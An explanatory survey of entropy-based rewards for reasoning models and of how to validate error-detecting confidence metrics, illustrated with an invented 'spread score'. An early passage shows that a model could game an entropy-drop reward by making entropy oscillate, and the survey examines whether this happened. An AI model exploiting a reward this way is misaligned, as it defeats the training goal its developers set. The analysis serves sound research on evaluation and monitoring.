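A correct answer earns 1 plus 0.3 times the score, up to a maximum of 1.5, and a wrong answer earns 0.1 regardless of its entropy. For example, if the entropies are 0.2, 1.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the drops are 1.4 and 0.6. The score is then 1.98/1.79, or 1.11, so a correct answer earns 1.33.

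A second training phase rewards shorter responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy, averaged over five benchmarks, was 68.4% in the best of four runs and 66.1% in the average run. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 64.2%.

However, the score doesn't measure how far entropy falls overall. Before the small noise correction, total rises minus total drops equals the last entropy minus the first. In the example, the drops add up to 2.0 even though entropy ends higher than it started, because the rises add up to 2.1. A model could therefore increase its score by making entropy go up and down repeatedly.

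The researchers checked for such cycles and found that the ratio of rises to drops stayed close to 1. But this ratio has to be close to 1 in any long trace, whether or not the model exploits the reward. They also found that the number of changes of direction per GSM8K trace fell from 1,013 after ordinary reinforcement learning to 610 after both phases. But responses also shortened, from 2,281 to 1,324 tokens, so the number of changes per token hardly differed (0.44 and 0.46), and the lower count doesn't rule out exploitation either.

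After the first phase, the drops added up to an average of 280.8 per GSM8K trace. Under the published settings, that total would give a response of about 1,600 tokens a bonus of roughly 11 before the cap, so nearly every correct trace would get the maximum of 1.5. Either the program differs from the published formula, or the entropy bonus can't have distinguished much between correct traces.

### Does confidence still separate right from wrong?

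Ordinary reinforcement learning can also reduce entropy, even when the reward depends only on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues cite an empirical formula for this:

accuracy = b − a × exp(entropy)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to the training run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. But Liu cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers raised token entropy while lowering answer entropy, so a monitor's threshold may need to be raised or lowered.

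*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests that such training can weaken the signal. After GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave its responses higher probabilities, and the average gap in probability between right and wrong responses shrank. It shrank further when training used only tokens from responses that scored at or above their group's average. But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a lower AUROC if the spread within each group shrinks too. For normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.76 whether right and wrong responses average 0.80 and 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, or 0.92 and 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.04.

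On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better in the model they had rewarded for self-certainty than in the one they had rewarded for correct answers. This is the opposite of what the simple example with 100 problems predicts. They report an effect size from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks as AUROC does. The two models had similar accuracy, so the larger effect size should correspond to a higher AUROC. *Know What You Know* also found an improvement after ordinary reinforcement learning, when the relationship between surprisal and errors changed to the expected direction.

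*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked AUROC during training for confidence that the model states in words. Under standard reinforcement learning, calibration error fell while AUROC got worse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that calibration error can fall only because accuracy rises. For example, if a model's stated confidence is always 90%, its calibration error falls from 30 to 10 percentage points when its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Its AUROC stays at 0.5 because the stated confidence never varies.

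A reward can also be designed to keep the metric informative. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) gives correct answers a bonus proportional to exp(−entropy) and wrong answers a penalty of the same form. This factor is 0.90 at an entropy of 0.1 and 0.37 at an entropy of 1, so a confident error is penalised more than an uncertain one. *ERR+* has no such penalty, so its reward does not discourage the same entropy drops in wrong answers. Penalising confident errors requires labelled answers during training, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* warns that methods that train confidence and correctness together often improve calibration but reduce accuracy.

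## How should a metric be checked against known errors?

A sound test uses reasoning traces in which people or reliable programs have already located the errors. To pass, a metric must catch errors that length, question difficulty and token entropy would miss, and acting on its warnings must lead to more correct answers. Researchers have sometimes checked a metric only against another indirect measure, which is much weaker evidence.

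The procedure below uses an imagined metric, the spread score, as its example. The score is based on the suspicion that attention becomes diffuse when reasoning fails. It is the attention entropy at one layer divided by its maximum, ln n, averaged over every token in a reasoning step. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a high value flags a possible failure. All results for the spread score are invented.

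### Test against errors, not another proxy

Software engineers have been through this problem with neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced to judge how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a neural network:

neuron coverage = units that at least one input activates above a threshold / all units

The idea of neuron coverage comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. *DeepXplore* reported that 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, and concluded that neuron coverage measures thoroughness better than code coverage does. But this comparison of two indirect measures doesn't establish that inputs with higher coverage reveal more defects. Other researchers nevertheless developed variants and used coverage to generate tests.

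Doubts about neuron coverage grew from 2019, when *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* appeared. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of test inputs for eight networks. They used standard attacks, which change an input slightly until the network misreads it, and added a term that raises coverage. In 64 comparisons, coverage correlated strongly and positively with attack success in only 2 and negatively in 33. The design may partly explain the negative result, because the attacks had to both raise coverage and fool the network. The researchers claim that the correlation is lacking, but they don't claim that coverage is useless.

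*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that retrained networks didn't improve in line with coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with four datasets and nine networks. Networks retrained on inputs that raised coverage were not significantly better than networks retrained on inputs that didn't.

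A successor called NLC, introduced in 2023, measures how much the units in each layer vary, alone and together. Its developers validated it against a ranking of test sets that they assumed to be correct. For example, they assumed that ordinary images should rank above images altered slightly without changing the network's predictions. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 101 networks with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults and the altered ones 46. This contradicts the assumed ranking, although a difference of two doesn't show that the altered images are better.

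Shuffling the same images also changed NLC by up to 10.42%. The order matters because NLC's developers ignore inputs that lower the score. They do this because the score is based on variance, which can fall as inputs are added. If a unit's outputs are 10 and −10, their variance is 100, and adding outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage measures on real or injected faults.

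### An attention-entropy score without an error test

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use a metric much like the spread score. They average attention entropy over all heads and layers and convert it into a drift value:

drift = 0.85 × attention entropy − 2.5

The program intervenes when the running total of these values reaches 5.0. The paper's main evidence is a reported correlation of 0.88 between the running total and "semantic drift" in more than 500 runs of LLaMA-3-70B. Semantic drift is the distance between the model's hidden state and an "ideal" state that the paper attributes to GPT-4o.

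Neither variable in this correlation measures reasoning errors. A sound solution that takes a different route from GPT-4o's could be far from the ideal state. The paper also doesn't explain how a comparable state was obtained from GPT-4o, whose hidden states OpenAI doesn't publish. And if the running total and the distance both grow during a trace, they will correlate even if attention entropy is unrelated to errors.

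Even a strong correlation with a proxy guarantees little. If a metric has a correlation of r₁ with a proxy, and the proxy has a correlation of r₂ with errors, the metric's own correlation with errors can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Values of 0.88 and 0.5 give a range of 0.03 to 0.85. The metric could be almost useless or very good, and only testing it on known errors can show which.

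Li and colleagues marked by hand the step at which each of 100 traces went wrong, but used these labels only to set the two numbers in the formula. They treated every step before that point as stable and every step from then on as unstable, so any quantity that grows during a trace would fit the labels to some extent. Attention entropy can grow simply because there are more tokens to attend to.

They also report that the chance of "logical divergence" exceeds 85% once the total crosses the threshold. But in their main results, the model solves only 12.5% of Omni-MATH problems without intervention. If divergence means a wrong final answer, an alarm at a random moment would be correct 87.5% of the time. The worked example also doesn't match the formula. Attention entropy jumps from a baseline of 0.8 to 3.2 at step 15, and the reported total is 5.2, but under the formula, fourteen steps at the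 baseline would bring the total to about −25.

### Choose labels for the failure that matters

The inventors of the spread score want an alarm at the step where the reasoning goes wrong, so they need labels for steps. Other purposes allow simpler labels, but every kind has its own mistakes:

| Label | What it judges | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Agreement with an answer key | The key may be wrong. On ProcessBench, 3.5% to 51.8% of right answers contained a faulty step, depending on the problem set |
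| Human step labels | Each step up to the first error | The first three annotators agreed on only 48% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that ProcessBench kept |
| Formal proof checker | A proof written in a formal language | Wrongly accepted proofs are very rare, but time limits and other technical problems can lead to the rejection of sound ones |
| Model judge | Steps or answers | In Ni and colleagues' tests, a judge disagreed with human annotators on 1% to 13% of steps |

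Formal checkers are the strictest, but no proof assistant can check the natural-language solutions that models write, as Kim and colleagues point out in their study of attention curvature. Someone first has to translate the solution into formal language, and the translation may state a different theorem or repair a gap in the argument. The checker may also reject sound reasoning because it was translated poorly.

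Model judges take less work, and some come close to human agreement. *The Illusion of Progress* measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.80 among the annotators, 0.72 between the judge and the annotators, and 0.14 between word overlap and the annotators. The judge and word overlap each found 95.7% of the errors the annotators marked, so they differ almost entirely in how many sound answers they wrongly marked as errors. These figures come from a sample with many disputed answers, so a team that uses a judge should also have experts check a random sample.

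For the spread score, the team collects 600 maths problems and has the model write four traces for each. Experts label the steps in half of the traces, which will serve as the final test. A judge model from a different family labels the other half, and experts check a random sample of its labels.

### Check the answer key

Errors in the answer key matter most when the model is accurate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the key is wrong for 20 of the questions it gets right. The labels then show 60 errors. A monitor that flagged all 40 real errors and nothing else would appear to miss a third of the 60. The 20 mislabeled answers would also look like confident errors, because the model was sure of an answer that was right.

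In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) found label errors throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them. Leading models at the time still failed some elementary word problems after the revision, so correcting the labels still leaves some model errors for testing a monitor.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) had two independent solvers verify every answer key. A team with fewer resources could recheck the questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. It should also recheck a random sample of the rest. The reviewers shouldn't know the metric's scores, because they might then correct only the labels that count against the metric. The same risk arose with the relabelled proofs in *Geometry of Reason*.

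### Record lucky answers and repaired mistakes

A correct final answer can follow from invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next step writes the correct answer, x = 73. Under the step labels for the spread score, an alarm at the wrong equation counts as a hit.

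The check needs a separate rule for mistakes that the model later corrects. Under the same paper's labelling instructions, "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" is not an error, because the model corrects itself. This makes sense for a finished solution, but a live monitor has to flag the step or let it pass before the correction appears. An alarm at "1+1=3" correctly detects a mistake, but discarding the trace at that point would lose a sound solution.

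The experts record the first wrong step, the step where the model corrects it (if it does), and whether the final answer is right. In the main results, a trace is faulty if it contains an error that the model never corrects. The team measures an alarm's delay from the first uncorrected error. It reports alarms on corrected errors separately, because the value of these alarms depends on what the operator does next.

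### Fix the metric before the test

The team splits the problems into two halves and keeps all four traces of each problem in the same half. If a problem's traces were in both halves, a classifier could learn that the problem is hard and appear to recognise errors in its traces. Near-duplicates, such as the same problem with different numbers, also belong in the same half.

Using the first half, the team chooses layer 20, confirms that high values are suspicious and sets the threshold at 0.70. At this threshold, 5% of the sound traces in that half raise at least one alarm. The team writes down these choices, along with the number of layers and formulas it tried, before looking at the second half. If it then changes the layer because of the test results, it needs to test again on new problems.

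Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. In the curvature study, Kim and colleagues split each problem set into five parts. They fitted each classifier on three parts, used a fourth to choose between versions and tested on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was the test set once. They repeated this with ten random splits. But they trained and tested each classifier on solutions by the same model, so the results don't show how well it would work on a different model.

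### Include confident errors

The second half contains 1,200 traces, of which the experts find 900 sound and 300 faulty. The team sorts the errors into wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood questions and missing conditions. It separately reports traces that never finish.

An error of any of these types can also be a confident error, which the team defines in advance as an error in a step whose token entropy is below the average for sound steps. Suppose there are 22 confident errors and the spread score catches 11. Its recall is 50%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 69%. The team should collect more confident errors before drawing a conclusion.

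Problems with a hidden flaw are one source of further errors. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems in which changing one value or assumption makes the second version physically impossible. Three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. At that rate, it would take about 750 replies to collect 100 such failures. A team would still need to check the entropy of each reply, since the model may be uncertain in some cases where it gives a solution.

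### Measure what the metric adds

The team next tests whether the spread score outperforms simpler predictors. These must be available while the model writes, so the team uses the number of tokens so far instead of the final length. It estimates difficulty from the question alone, for example with a text classifier trained on how often the model solved other problems. If a competition orders its problems by difficulty, the problem's number may be enough.

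The team combines these predictors in a logistic classifier, fits it on the first half and adds one predictor at a time. Each version gets a threshold that flags 5% of sound traces. A faulty trace counts as caught if an alarm comes at or after the first erroneous step:

| Predictors | Faulty traces caught |
|---|---|
| Spread score alone | 33% |
| Step number and tokens so far | 14% |
| The same, plus question difficulty | 26% |
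| The same, plus token entropy | 35% |
| The same, plus the spread score | 38% |

Adding the spread score to the first four predictors catches only 9 more of the 300 faulty traces, a gain of 3 percentage points, although the score looks promising alone. If the 95% interval for this gain runs from −1 to 7 points, the test hasn't shown that the spread score adds anything. An operator could then use the first four predictors and avoid extracting attention shares.

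Researchers should also compare a new metric with simpler formulas that use the same internal values. When Kim and colleagues added attention entropy and two other simple attention statistics to ReProbe, the probe's score rose about a third as much as it did when they added curvature, so part of the improvement from curvature may not require it. Their significance tests compare the probe with curvature only to the original probe, not to the probe with the simpler statistics.

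### Hold the question and the style constant

Next, the team compares sound and faulty traces of the same problem after the same number of tokens. This requires problems with both kinds of trace, and the AUROC counts only pairs from the same problem. If the spread score has an AUROC of 0.71 when all problems are pooled but only 0.53 within problems, it is mostly detecting which problems are hard.

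The team can test whether the spread score responds to style rather than errors by changing single steps. It takes 100 correct reasoning traces and makes two altered copies of each. If the original step is "56 + 5 = 61", one copy has "5 + 56 = 61" and the other has "56 + 5 = 63". The model reads all three versions, and the team compares the spread score at the altered step. If the score rises in 70 of the faulty copies and 64 of the harmless ones, it is responding mainly to the change itself, not the error. Ideally, the model should find the two alterations about equally improbable, so that improbability alone can't explain a difference in the score.

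Artificial errors can't replace the model's own mistakes. Yang and Wang's pairs have an advantage here because the model writes its own solution to each of two almost identically worded problems.

### Report what an operator would see

Recall over whole traces doesn't reveal when the alarms sound. For the spread score alone, the 300 faulty traces divide as follows:

| First alarm | Traces |
|---|---|
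| Before the first erroneous step | 12 |
| At the first erroneous step | 30 |
| One or two steps later | 45 |
| More than two steps later | 24 |
| Never | 189 |

Recall would be 37% if any alarm in a faulty trace counted as a hit, but 12 of those alarms came before the error, so the correct figure is 33%. If an operator can act only within two steps of the error, the useful recall is 25%. The team should also report the delay between error and alarm in tokens, because a step may be one line or half a page.

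For sound traces, both the share that raise an alarm and the number of alarms per trace matter. Of the 900 sound traces, 45 (5%) raise at least one alarm. Some raise several, so there are 72 alarms in total, or 0.08 per sound trace. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 sound traces a day would get about 800 false alarms.

The intervals have to reflect the number of problems as well as the number of traces. Four traces of the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than traces of four different problems. A common approximation is

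effective number of traces = traces / (1 + (traces per problem − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation within problems is 0.5, the 1,200 traces provide only about as much information as 480 independent ones. To get a confidence interval without this approximation, the team can draw 300 problems at random from the test half, allowing repeats, and include all four of a problem's traces each time it is drawn. The team then recalculates recall, repeats the procedure 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

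Finally, the team applies the spread score to a task and a model that were not used to design it, first with the threshold of 0.70 and then with a threshold reset on sound traces from the new setting. If only the reset threshold works, the metric transfers, but each new setting will need its own labelled traces. If neither works, the layer or the direction may have changed, or the metric may have depended on something particular to the original problems.

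### Test whether acting on the alarm helps

The team should randomise the response to alarms, because an accurate alarm is of little use if the model can't recover, and an intervention that helps at any time may make an inaccurate alarm seem useful. When the spread score raises an alarm, the program intervenes in a random half of the cases and lets the model continue in the other half. A third group of traces gets the same intervention at random steps, about as often. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the intervention works, and comparing the first and third shows whether its timing matters.

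Randomising at the alarm also requires fewer traces than comparing complete systems. The spread score raises an alarm in 156 of the 1,200 test traces, or 13%. Suppose intervening increases accuracy in these traces from 35% to 50%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 170 traces with alarms in each group, or roughly 2,600 traces altogether. Averaged over all traces, the same benefit is only about 2 percentage points, so comparing complete systems would take around 7,500 traces per group. Both sample sizes increase if there are several traces per problem.

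When Li and colleagues' alarm sounds, the model has to summarise its verified progress, and the program then deletes the earlier reasoning and restarts from the summary. This raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3-70B on Omni-MATH from 12.5% to 42.7%. But they didn't test the intervention at other times, and asking a model to review its work could help at any point. Shorter reasoning may help too. In the same comparison, CoT-Valve, which penalises long output, reached 40.2% with about a third fewer tokens.

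The reported accuracies also need checking. For LLaMA-3-8B on Omni-MATH, the paper gives both 56.8% and 49.7% under identical settings. In another comparison, the closely related LLaMA-3.1-70B scores 76.8% on this benchmark without any intervention, about six times the 12.5% reported for LLaMA-3-70B.

The wording of an intervention can also do harm. Yang and Wang retested four models after replacing the reply option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer valid ones. Telling a model to look for an error after a false alarm could similarly disrupt sound reasoning. The team should therefore report how many wrong answers the intervention corrected, how many right answers it made wrong and how many extra tokens it used.
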